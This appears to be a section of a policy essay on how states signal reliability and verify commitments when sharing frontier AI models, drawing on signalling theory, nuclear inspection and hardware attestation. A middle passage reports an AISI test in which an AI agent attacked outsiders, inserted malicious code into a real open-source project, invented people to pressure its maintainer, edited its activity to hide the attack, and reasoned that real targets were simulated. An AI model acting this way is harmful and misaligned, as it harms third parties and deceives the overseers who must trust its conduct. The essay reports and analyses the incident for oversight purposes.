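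Testers can make their tests more realistic so that models are less likely to suspect they are being tested, but this can also make the tests less safe. In AISI's July incident, the agents that attacked real people had internet access because AISI wanted to match the tools of a real attacker. AISI then tested Astra in a full simulation, which could hurt nobody but was probably easier for a model to recognize as a test. An institute that promises its partners both safe and realistic testing will sometimes have to choose between them, and the partners should ask which one they are getting.

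## How signals build trust between states

The US government cannot see everything that happens to an American model in London, but it can draw conclusions from what the British government does in public. A signal is an act or statement that changes what others believe about something they cannot see, in this case whether a partner will guard the technology and use it as agreed.

A promise not to misuse a shared model is the simplest signal, but it carries little information. A government that intends to keep the promise will make it, and so will one that plans to copy the model for its armed forces, because neither loses anything by making it. Economists call this cheap talk. In *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, Trager discusses Crawford and Sobel's result that cheap talk is more informative between parties that want the same thing. American officials can therefore put some trust in a British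 warning that a model helps people make nerve agents, since both governments want to prevent that. They have less reason to trust a British promise to keep the model away from GCHQ, because the two governments' interests differ there.

A statement can also be informative if it is risky to make. Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a threat over one issue can damage the whole relationship between two states, so a state that cares little about the issue has a reason not to make it. If Britain threatened to end joint testing unless AISI received models on time, the threat would cost no money, but it would put cooperation on intelligence and defence at some risk, so Washington would have grounds to take it seriously.

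### What makes a signal believable

The standard account of informative signals comes from economics. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined an employer who cannot tell productive applicants from unproductive ones before hiring them. Productive workers are worth 2 to the employer and unproductive workers are worth 1. Anyone can get more education, but each unit costs an unproductive worker 1 and a productive worker only a half. If the employer pays 2 to everyone with at least *y* units and 1 to everyone else, education brings a benefit of 1. The employer can then tell the two groups apart as long as

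*y*/2 < 1 < *y*

or, in words, as long as the signal costs less than its benefit for the productive worker and more than its benefit for the unproductive one. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units works, even if the education teaches nothing useful. Raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 tells the employer nothing more and only makes productive workers pay more, so a supplier state gains nothing by demanding grander gestures than it needs.

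A signal of reliability has to be harder to send for a government with something to hide than for a reliable one. Governments find it hard to meet this condition by spending money. A large budget costs both kinds of government the same amount, and the unreliable one may gain more from access because it can put the model to forbidden uses as well as permitted ones. A supplier that asked only for heavy spending might therefore choose the partners who most wanted to misuse its technology.

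Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make their signals costly. They can sink costs upfront, as when they mobilise troops, or tie their hands by accepting a penalty if they break their word, as when they make a public commitment that voters will hold them to. A receiving state sinks costs when it builds a secure data centre, and ties its hands when it signs a contract that lets the supplier end all access after a breach. Tying hands suits custody better because an honest custodian expects never to incur the penalty, though the penalty worries a dishonest one only if it expects to be caught.

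*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs must be paid in the future whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the sender can recover them by keeping its word. A data centre built to hold a partner's model could be an example, since the builder recovers its money only if the sharing goes ahead and lasts. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made signals more credible than free ones even when the costs were low, while the other kinds of cost did so only when they were high.

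### When sharing is worth the risk

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier gains 4 if it shares a model and the partner guards it, and loses 10 if the partner lets it leak. If *p* is the probability that the partner is reliable, the expected value of sharing is

4*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 14*p* − 10

which is positive only if *p* is above 10/14, or about 0.71. A supplier that starts at 0.60 should refuse, because it would lose 1.6 on average.

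The partner then founds a safety body, which 95 per cent of reliable states and 80 per cent of unreliable ones would do. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a new estimate of

(0.60 × 0.95) ÷ (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.80) ≈ 0.64

and the supplier should still refuse. If the partner instead admits foreign inspectors, which 95 per cent of reliable states but only 10 per cent of unreliable ones would do, the same calculation gives 0.93. Sharing is now worth about 3.1 on average.

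The two signals differ only in how many unreliable states would send them. When 95 per cent of reliable states would send a signal, it raises the supplier's confidence that the sender is reliable above 0.71 only if fewer than 57 per cent of unreliable states would also send it.

The absence of a weak signal can still be informative. If the partner did not found a safety body, the supplier's estimate of the probability that the partner is reliable would fall from 0.60 to about 0.27, because almost every reliable state would found one.

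Weak signals could also add up in principle. Three independent signals as weak as founding a safety body would take the supplier just over the threshold. But such signals are rarely independent. A government that founds an institute to look respectable will probably sign memoranda for the same reason, so a supplier that has already seen the institute learns little from the memoranda.

### Starting small

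A supplier that doesn't trust a partner enough to share everything can start with something less dangerous. The political scientist Andrew Kydd's model of reassurance describes two states, each unsure whether the other wants mutual cooperation or would rather take advantage of it. A trustworthy state makes a concession that leaves it slightly exposed. An untrustworthy state is less willing to do this, because it would give up an advantage for cooperation it doesn't much want. If both states make the concession, each has more reason to trust the other and can risk more next time. This works when trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation, and when the two sides aren't too suspicious at the start to make a first concession.

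Kydd applied the model to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, whose arms cuts persuaded many Western officials that Soviet aims had changed. Yoder and Haynes tested the model in laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts.

For AI, the natural first step is access through the developer's interface, which the supplier can cut off at any time. If the supplier gains 1 from good conduct at this stage and loses 1 from a leak, sharing makes sense when the probability of good conduct is above 0.5, so a supplier that puts it at 0.60 can go ahead. Later steps might be sharing a model with its safeguards off and eventually the weights.

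This approach is weak against a dishonest partner that is patient enough to behave well until it receives what it wants. If 80 per cent of unreliable partners would handle interface access properly in the hope of getting the weights, the supplier learns no more from their good conduct than it did from the founding of an institute. The early steps must therefore include something a dishonest partner would be tempted to misuse straight away, such as details of an unpatched vulnerability.

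### What safety bodies signal

Governments do seven things with safety bodies that a partner might take as signals of reliability. This ranking, from weakest to strongest, is a judgement about how readily an unreliable state would do each of them.

| Act | Main cost to the state | Would an unreliable state do it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a memorandum | Officials' time | Almost always |
| Founding a body | A small budget | Usually |
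| Funding it well | Money every year | Often, if it wants the expertise for itself |
| Seconding staff | Scarce experts; a host also exposes its routines | It would gladly send staff but might not host them |
| Publishing findings that embarrass a domestic or allied company | The goodwill of the company and perhaps of an ally | Sometimes, especially if the facts would come out anyway |
| Giving the body legal independence | Ministers' control over it | Seldom, if the law is strong |
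| Admitting foreign testers | Secrets, and the chance to hide misconduct | Rarely, unless it controls what they see |

Memoranda do little to distinguish between partners. *International Institutions* (Martin, 2010) describes how institutions might influence states by creating commitments and by serving as costly signals. A memorandum that either side can leave by giving notice creates little commitment and is a weak signal. Founding a safety body distinguishes between partners only slightly better. As Belfield (2024) noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, China had also committed to establishing one, so having such a body does not separate Washington's allies from its main rival.

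Spending is better evidence, but only that Britain wants to understand advanced AI. A government that wanted only a façade would not pay for AISI's 100 or more technical staff every year, but one that wanted to exploit American models for its own purposes would need the same staff. Spence similarly argues that a characteristic can be a signal for one type of job and not for another.

A state gives a stronger signal of trustworthiness by hosting foreign engineers on secondment than by sending its own. An unreliable state would gladly send engineers to a foreign institute, where they could learn its methods and perhaps its secrets, but foreign engineers at its own institute will notice if intelligence agency staff repeatedly use the test machines. Britain's agreements are vague about staff exchanges, so a partner should wait to see whether Britain hosts engineers or only sends them.

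An institute builds little trust with other states by publishing embarrassing findings about a rival country's company, as in the joint British and American assessment of China's Kimi K3. It builds more when the findings concern a domestic company, or one it depends on for access.

AISI is part of the science department, so it has no legal independence. A law could bar ministers from directing its tests, suppressing its findings or dismissing its head without cause. Those limits would constrain an unreliable government most when it wanted to misuse sensitive technology. Parliament could repeal the law, but only in public, which would warn the United States. Britain could pass the law without waiting for an American concession, which makes it a useful first move when neither government wants to take the first step internationally.

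Admitting foreign testers is the strongest signal because they might discover what an unreliable state wants to hide. Reliable states also have reasons to refuse, such as protecting their own systems' defences, so a refusal should lower a partner's trust much less than an acceptance raises it.

### AISI's report on Mythos 5

In July 2026, AI agents attacked outsiders during an AISI hacking test. AISI's disclosure of the incident is a good candidate for a costly signal because it embarrassed both AISI and a company that AISI relies on. In its report of 4 August, AISI attributed 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions it counted to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

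In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing platform. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving the change. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code and AISI found no resulting harm, but AISI wrote that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

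AISI also listed its own mistakes. It had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going out of bounds.

On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published companion studies. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced behaviour in other companies' models. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic accepted that in nine of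 43 runs its model had taken unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

Most of the measurable burden came from the incident, not from publishing it. AISI stopped the related evaluations and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. It also began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. An institute that kept the incident secret would have needed to do much the same.

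Publishing the report put AISI's reputation and its relationship with Anthropic at risk. The effect on its reputation was mixed. The next day, Simon Willison's Weblog, a blog on software and AI, described AISI as having "accidentally attacked other companies". Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quoted Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, as saying "This is a good group".

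Anthropic responded cooperatively, saying in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that it looked forward to partnering with AISI to learn more. Four weeks later it withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, but probably not as punishment. Stan relays the explanation that the White House wanted to test the model first, and AISI published its October study alongside Anthropic's, which would be odd if the two had fallen out. The report may therefore have done AISI little harm. But the signal depends on the harm AISI could have expected in August, when it ran a real risk of angering a major supplier of models.

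The harder problem is that AISI might not have been able to keep the incident quiet. The malicious code was on a public website, a maintainer had already caught it, and GitHub could investigate the accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic had also just reported incidents, which made a confession less embarrassing. If 90 per cent of honest institutes would have published but only 30 per cent of dishonest ones, the report raises a partner's confidence in AISI's honesty from 0.60 to 0.82. If the public traces would have forced 70 per cent of dishonest institutes to publish, that confidence rises only to 0.66.

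The report is therefore most informative where it discloses things nobody outside AISI could have discovered. GitHub might have exposed the attack, but it could not have known about the faulty instructions or AISI's failure to rethink its rules on internet access. AISI also said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, which an institute with more to hide would avoid. A partner can reasonably conclude that AISI is candid about its failures and willing to publish bad news about an ally's company. The report is much weaker evidence that the British government would keep a model away from its intelligence services, because admitting an accident is different from choosing not to use a useful tool.

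### Confidence-building measures

Governments also try to reduce suspicion through confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps such as notifications and visits. During the Cold War, for example, the United States, the Soviet Union and most European countries agreed in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days in advance, so that nobody would mistake an exercise for an invasion.

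Notifications of military exercises help states that don't want to fight avoid frightening one another, but an aggressor can use them as cover. Russia invaded Ukraine, a fellow member of the OSCE, in 2022 after months of troop movements that it described as exercises. *The Puzzle of Trust in IR*, a London School of Economics thesis, argues that the OSCE, which grew out of Helsinki, has fostered a "propensity to trust" among its members. That was too hopeful, at least about Russia.

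Belfield's proposals suggest what similar measures for AI might look like. Developers would notify their government before a very large training run, report big data centres and share the results of safety tests. Governments would then harmonise these rules through an international agency. The agency would grow out of the network of safety institutes, starting with evaluations and later trying out audits and inspections of data centres. This is close to Kydd's idea of small steps, though the early steps are so easy that even an unreliable state could take them.

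Safety bodies could start with smaller commitments, such as telling one another about testing incidents within a few days, keeping a phone line open for emergencies, and exchanging visits. A partner would learn little from each routine notice but a lot if the notices stopped, for the same reason that a missing institute lowered the estimate to 0.27. Silence is informative only once notices are regular, which is a good reason to start while relations are friendly.

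### One act, several audiences

Different audiences may interpret the same public act differently. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic gave European organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos 5. The American order of 12 June, meant partly to keep adversaries from exploiting the model, ended that access. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concluded from this that the strongest cyber defences of Sweden, an American ally, would depend on access that a foreign government could revoke. They also treated AISI's findings about Mythos 5 as a reason for mid-sized countries to build frontier models together, a conclusion AISI had not drawn.

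Anthropic's decision not to submit its next model to AISI produced a similar split. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier AI. An American official later presented the policy as a question of who tests first.

Extra audiences also make a signal less informative, because they give an unreliable state other reasons to send it. Britain might fund AISI to reassure Washington, but also to attract AI investors or to show voters that ministers take the risks seriously. Suppose these other rewards raise the share of unreliable states sending the strong signal in the earlier example from 10 to 50 per cent. The supplier's estimate then rises to 0.74, barely enough to justify sharing, instead of 0.93.

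Even officials in the same government may disagree about a signal because they started with different beliefs. The strong signal raises one American official's belief from 0.60 to 0.93, but it raises a colleague's only from 0.10 to 0.51, and the colleague will still vote against sharing. American officials argued in this way over Gorbachev's concessions in the 1980s.

The objection holds for acts that please everyone, but a domestic audience can also make a signal more believable. *Getting Your Message Across*, a doctoral dissertation on reassurance between adversaries, argues that cost alone does not explain which signals policymakers believe. They look at whether the other side's leaders have risked their political position by giving up some control over politics at home. Voters and opposition parties then help make the signal credible, because they can punish the leader who sent it.

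*Domestic sources of international reputation* (Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, 2023) reports experiments in which people judged hypothetical cases that differed in several details at once. It found that many domestic choices affect a state's reputation abroad. One of its examples is President Reagan's decision in 1981 to dismiss 11,345 striking air traffic controllers, although the public sympathised with them. The study concerns how a state will behave in a crisis, so it offers some support for the general idea that domestic choices affect reputation abroad, but less for any particular claim about guarding AI.

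A government can therefore reduce misreading by choosing acts that have few other explanations and by telling the partner privately what it means by them. Making AISI legally independent would be one such act. It would win few votes and attract little investment, and ministers would lose control over an institute whose findings could embarrass them, so Washington would find it hard to dismiss the law as a gesture to somebody else. It could much more easily dismiss a larger budget or another memorandum, which ministers can announce to every audience without risk.

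## What verification requires and what institutes could do

Even a law that made AISI independent would leave American officials guessing how Britain treats their models from how British politicians behave. Verification would show them more directly whether Britain keeps a specific commitment. It needs five things:

1. A precise commitment. Two governments could argue for years over whether "we will keep the weights safe" still held after an incident. One extra copy would plainly break a promise that "these weights will exist only on the 64 machines in this room until 30 June".
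2. Evidence that the other side cannot freely choose, such as the logs of a machine that the inspectors picked themselves.
3. A known chance of detecting a breach. If nobody has estimated it, a clean result could mean that the partner is honest or that the check is useless.
4. Detection in time to act. A supplier that discovers a secret training project after it has finished has prevented nothing.
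5. An agreed response, which might start with a request for an explanation and end with the loss of all access.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), defines verification more narrowly as detecting breaches and treats the response separately. In nuclear control, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) likewise looks for breaches and refers them to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Britain and the United States would be unlikely to take a dispute about model weights to the Security Council, so they would have to agree on their own procedure in advance. That procedure should also cover stalling. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a breach when a state refuses to cooperate.

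### Why testing a model is not enough

Safety bodies mostly do evaluation, which can be excellent without all five parts of verification. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises, it measured the model's behaviour but had no promise to check. OpenAI supplied the model. Nobody can say how likely the exercises were to miss a dangerous tendency, particularly since models may recognise a test. AISI did the testing before the release, early enough to be useful, but it had no power to delay the launch whatever it found.

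Baker and colleagues divide the verification of large AI projects into four tasks. Verifiers must check that a country produced its declared models and outputs in the way it says, and that those models have the required properties. To detect undeclared activity, they must also account for all the computing at known data centres and look for hidden ones. Safety institutes are good at testing a model's properties but have done little publicly on the other three tasks.

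Governments aren't far ahead of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that British, European and American policy all relied on companies' own figures for the computing power they use, with no independent technical way to check them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Chinese and foreign contributors, was a little more encouraging, judging that over 40 per cent of 24 countries had fairly stable arrangements for independent verification and compliance review. But it assessed published arrangements, and a country can have good procedures for checking its own companies without letting a foreign government check anything.

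### How many checks are enough

If one check has a probability *p* of detecting a breach, and *n* checks are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them detects it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each check has a 30 per cent chance of detecting a breach (*p* = 0.3), five checks detect it 83 per cent of the time, eight checks 94 per cent, and nine checks more than 95 per cent. Fairly weak checks can therefore deter cheating if there are enough of them.

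The checks also have to be independent, and they often share a weakness. Five inspectors who read the same forged log will all miss the breach. Suppose a cheat has an even chance of finding a trick that fools every check, and each check otherwise detects the breach 60 per cent of the time. Each check still has an average *p* of 0.3, but five of them together now detect the breach only 49 per cent of the time, and no number of checks can do better than 50 per cent.

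A cheat can also avoid the checks altogether, for example by using a data centre that nobody has declared. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will take the route least likely to be detected, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest part. They propose combining six kinds of evidence that fail for different reasons: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Someone who can corrupt a chip's software would still have to falsify the power readings and keep the engineers quiet.

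More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags an honest partner 5 per cent of the time, nine independent checks produce at least one false alarm 37 per cent of the time. Partners should therefore agree to investigate a first alarm further and to penalise only discrepancies that the flagged partner cannot explain.

### The tested model is the deployed model

A British hospital that relies on AISI's test results needs to know that the developer is still running the model AISI tested. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, an essay by Amodo, a company that builds verification hardware, lists this among the claims developers should be able to prove.

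First, the developer makes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model by running its weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody can recover the weights from the string. AISI can therefore keep the fingerprint of the model it tested without holding the model.

The next step is to find out which weights the developer's servers have loaded. Attested hardware can do this using a trusted execution environment, a sealed region of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains the procedure. The processor measures the software inside the sealed region and signs a report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Whoever checks the signature remotely has to trust the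 manufacturer, which for the leading AI chips is usually an American company, so the arrangement would suit the US government better than the Chinese government.

Researchers have built systems that work this way. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), a start-up program compares the downloaded weights and settings with fixed fingerprints, and the model cannot load unless they match. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the idea to the test as well, using a signed statement that links the fingerprints of the model and the test to the result. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reduces overhead by measuring the weights once, at start-up, and reusing the measurement for every answer.

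A fingerprint match covers only what went into the fingerprint, so the fingerprint should include the filters and settings as well as the weights. Every update needs a new fingerprint. Developers often serve a compressed version of a model, which has a different fingerprint from the original, so the governments would have to agree on when a compressed version counts as the same model.

Repeated tests are a useful backup. AISI could send questions to the public service at unpredictable times and compare the answers with those of the tested model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) recommends such behavioural fingerprinting as an alternative to attestation, because attestation does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. It also found that the identifiers providers attach to their answers sometimes overlapped between differently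 named models, which makes them a poor substitute for testing. However, a dishonest provider might recognise AISI's questions or internet address and send those questions to the approved model. The tests also don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

The chance of detection is easy to calculate for this commitment, at least. If a developer runs a different model on 10 per cent of its servers, AISI must check the attestations of 29 randomly chosen servers to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong model. This assumes the developer gave AISI the full list of servers.

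The technology is good enough for a company to prove its honesty to customers, but probably not for rival states to prove theirs to each other. *Beyond Training* (2026) reported in September that cloud companies offered it only in part. Google, for example, sold protected virtual machines, but customers who used its Gemini models through the normal interface did not get that protection. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected simple versions soon but doubted that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that attestation reliable enough for governments was still at the research stage.

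### The weights stay at the agreed site

Suppose an American developer lets Britain run a model on government machines, on condition that the weights never leave the building. American inspectors would start by listing every machine that can hold the weights and sealing the cases. Inspectors can tell from a broken seal that someone has opened a machine, although the seal doesn't prevent it. Ansari argues that evidence of tampering is the right standard for AI hardware, because nuclear inspectors also rely on it and nobody can make equipment completely tamper-proof.

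The inspectors would then check the network cables. A strict limit on outgoing data could stretch the theft of a large model over months, but both governments have to believe that the limit is enforced. An American device on a British government network might be used to spy on Britain, and a British device might let the weights through. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record fingerprints of everything entering or leaving a group of AI chips, without requiring a processor that both sides trust. The gateway is so far only a schematic design. A thief could also hide weights in the model's ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) estimates that checking the answers could lengthen such a theft from two days to over a year.

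Inspectors would also make surprise visits, question staff and check the access logs against the seals and camera footage. Even so, they could only confirm that they had found no sign of copying. An employee with the right access might need only minutes to copy the weights to a drive, and later inspections would find no trace of a copy made before the first one. It would be more honest for the commitment to cover what inspectors can check, such as unopened machines and complete records of network traffic, than to claim that no copy exists anywhere.

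The main weakness of verification is that it may detect a theft too late. An inspector who discovers a theft a week later cannot get the weights back, so the supplier can only warn others and withhold its next model. The supplier may not know whom to blame, because the thief could have taken the developer's copy instead. Verification can still deter a government that wants access to future models, but it does much less against a spy who needs to succeed only once.

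### A computing site does no forbidden training

The American government might export enough chips to fill a data centre on condition that the buyer uses them to run approved models and not to train new military ones. Researchers have given this commitment more attention than the other two. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two of the reasons: advanced AI needs enormous computing power, and large computing sites are easier to detect than data or algorithms.

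Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a site records what its chips did, inspectors check the record, and the site shows that the unexplained time is too short for a forbidden training run. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm 6.9 million of them, 300,000 remain unexplained. A forbidden run that needs a million chip-hours could not have taken place that month, but four such months would leave enough unexplained time for one. The agreement therefore has to limit the running total of unexplained chip-hours as well as the monthly amount.

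Inspectors can check the records by rerunning a random sample of the declared work to see whether they get the same result, though they need a separate data centre that both sides trust with their secrets. They can also look for physical traces of training, such as power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that used such signals to identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but the users were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against people who disguise their work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) partly addresses this gap by comparing declared work with the electric current that a real Nvidia H200 chip draws. Checking a data centre with thousands of chips will be much harder.

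Alternatively, the governments could make large-scale training impractical at the site. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer questions mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. They think small changes to existing technology would be enough, and inspectors would not need to see any code. But developers are getting better at training over slow connections. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models were small by frontier standards, but governments may need to tighten the limit on outside links over time.

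These checks all concern a site that inspectors know about. If the buyer promises not to train such models anywhere, verifying that promise means searching the whole country for undeclared sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and concludes that this search would be the first part to fail as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-class chips, but might miss smaller ones. Public records don't fill this gap. The research group Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had located the buildings housing only 15 per cent of the total.

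Limits on how people use a model are even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that running a model takes relatively few chips, so classifiers would give high confidence in compliance only if inspectors monitored nearly all the relevant sites. A partnership would do better to make a commitment about one named building.

### How ready the methods are

| Method | Commitments it helps to check | State in 2026 |
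|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | All three | Usable now, but it takes many people and leaves gaps between visits |
| Fingerprints and attested hardware | Same model; approved use of a site | Working research systems and some commercial products; not secure enough against a state |
| Repeated questions to the public service | Same model | Usable now; weak if the provider recognises the tester |
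| Seals and tamper-evident cases | Weights stay; no forbidden training | Routine in nuclear inspection; suitable server cases still need design work |
| Network taps and gateways | Weights stay; no forbidden training | Mostly designs |
| Classifying work from power and traffic | No forbidden training | Works with cooperative users; unproven against cheats |
| Rerunning declared work | No forbidden training | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
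| Meters built into chips | No forbidden training | 18 months to four years of development, then about four more to spread widely |

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they covered needed years of research. They were still hopeful, because governments can often make up for the missing technology by admitting inspectors. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimated that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including installing purpose-built hardware and setting up a jointly verified data centre. Newer work has produced prototypes for fingerprints and power measurement, but the purpose-built hardware and the shared data centre are still missing. For now, inspection is the most readily available method but also the most intrusive, so progress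 depends at least as much on whether governments will admit inspectors as on engineering.

### Checking without seeing

Governments with nuclear weapons have already worked on how to prove something about an object without letting anyone examine it. A country that is about to dismantle a warhead wants to prove to an inspector that the warhead is real without revealing its design. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes the usual solution, an information barrier. A detector measures the object's radiation, electronics or software hide the raw data, and the inspector sees only "pass" or "fail".

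One version checks for agreed attributes, such as a minimum amount of plutonium, although the list of attributes can itself be sensitive. Another compares the object with a template, a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine. This comparison can be done without recording the secret. *ZKPs* (2020), a review, describes a system in which the country prepares two films, each with a reversed image of the warhead, and seals them in boxes. Radiation passes through the two objects onto the films. If the objects are identical and match the films, the images cancel out and both films turn a uniform grey. A country could cheat by preparing one film to match a fake, but this fails half the time if the inspector chooses at random which film goes with which object. By the detection formula, five rounds catch it 97 per cent of the time. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear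 warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated key parts of the method in an experiment.

Both versions have equivalents in AI. Comparing fingerprints works like a template, since it shows only whether two models are identical. Running an agreed test in sealed hardware works like an attribute check. AISI could supply secret questions about biological weapons, the developer could supply secret weights, and the hardware would release only whether the score was below an agreed limit. AISI would not have to reveal its questions or the developer its weights, which would ease the problem of test questions that are too dangerous to share.

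Two difficulties also carry over. The first is that each side will suspect a barrier built by the other, so both need to examine the design and pick at random which unit to use and which to take apart. The second is that a template is useful only if the original is representative. If a developer gives AISI a specially well-behaved model, the fingerprint can prove that another copy matches it, but not that either is representative.

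A pass-or-fail answer from an information barrier also means less for AI than for nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that trained experts can compare with objective standards, while AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour before it occurs. A model's score of 40 per cent on AISI's questions depends partly on the questions, whereas an amount of plutonium is a property of the object being measured. A bare "pass" also hides the transcripts that specialists would use to find out whether the test had gone wrong. Information barriers are therefore better suited to checking a model's identity than its safety.

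### Two rivals that inspect each other

For 35 years, a public body has verified a commitment between the governments of Brazil and Argentina. Both countries had advanced nuclear programmes under military rule in the 1970s and early 1980s, and outsiders feared that one or both would build a bomb. Dunlap (2022), in *ABACC to the future*, traces how they avoided this. They signed a first cooperation agreement in 1980. After both returned to civilian government, their presidents declared in 1985 that they would use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes. Delegations then toured each other's uranium enrichment plants, among the most sensitive sites in either country.

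In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina signed a treaty that created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). The Institute for Science and International Security's *ABACC* records a talk from the mid-1990s by Marco Marzo, an official of the agency. Marzo explained that the technical staff had first expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other country, with no new organisation. The two countries exchanged lists of sites and materials in January 1991 and began improvised inspections before they signed the treaty.

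ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Most inspectors work in their own country's nuclear industry and work for ABACC only during missions. Marzo said the agency tried to pair an expert in nuclear accounting with someone who ran or designed the same kind of plant, who would notice a suspicious change sooner. Inspectors may also enter military bases, sometimes unannounced. The secretariat has equal numbers from each country, its top post alternates between them every year, and laboratories in one country may analyse samples from the other. ABACC reports that in 2025 it had 98 inspectors, carried out 119 inspections and had 75 sites under its control. Dunlap puts its annual budget at about $5 million, a small fraction of AISI's.

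The system has all five parts of verification. The commitment covers all nuclear material in both countries. *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) reports that inspectors audit the records, then count, weigh and measure the material themselves, and check seals and camera footage. The agency works to a set standard of certainty, and it times inspections partly by how long a site would need to produce or convert material for misuse. If inspectors find a discrepancy that nobody can explain, the secretariat reports it to a commission of two members from each country, which informs the governments. A government that has broken the treaty must remedy the breach.

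The IAEA also provides an outside check on ABACC. Under an agreement with ABACC and the two governments, it inspects the same sites and must reach its own conclusions while avoiding needless duplication. Marzo admitted that these two aims conflicted, and complained that five or six inspectors sometimes crowded into a tiny laboratory with a few kilograms of uranium. The two agencies now share equipment under about 40 sets of common procedures. The overlap is worthwhile because other countries might otherwise suspect two friendly neighbours of covering for each other.

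### What carries over to AI

The inspectors' expertise carries over well to AI. A CAISI engineer who runs AI tests would notice odd things in AISI's machine room that a diplomat would miss. The order of events carries over too. Brazil and Argentina started with visits and lists, then wrote the treaty around practices their technicians already followed. AISI and CAISI have made a similar start by testing models together.

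Nuclear material accounting does not work for model weights. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains at a plant, but stealing a copy of a model leaves the original unchanged. Chips are a closer equivalent to uranium, because inspectors can count them and a chip cannot be in two places at once. A body modelled on ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspection agency, could therefore verify a promise about a computing site more easily than one about weights.

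Commercial secrets are also a bigger problem in AI inspections than in nuclear ones. Nuclear plants benefit from inspectors who have regular jobs in the industry, but an AI company's employee who inspected another AI company would be working for a competitor. An AI agency would have to recruit inspectors from safety institutes and universities and restrict which jobs they could take afterwards, which would make hiring harder.

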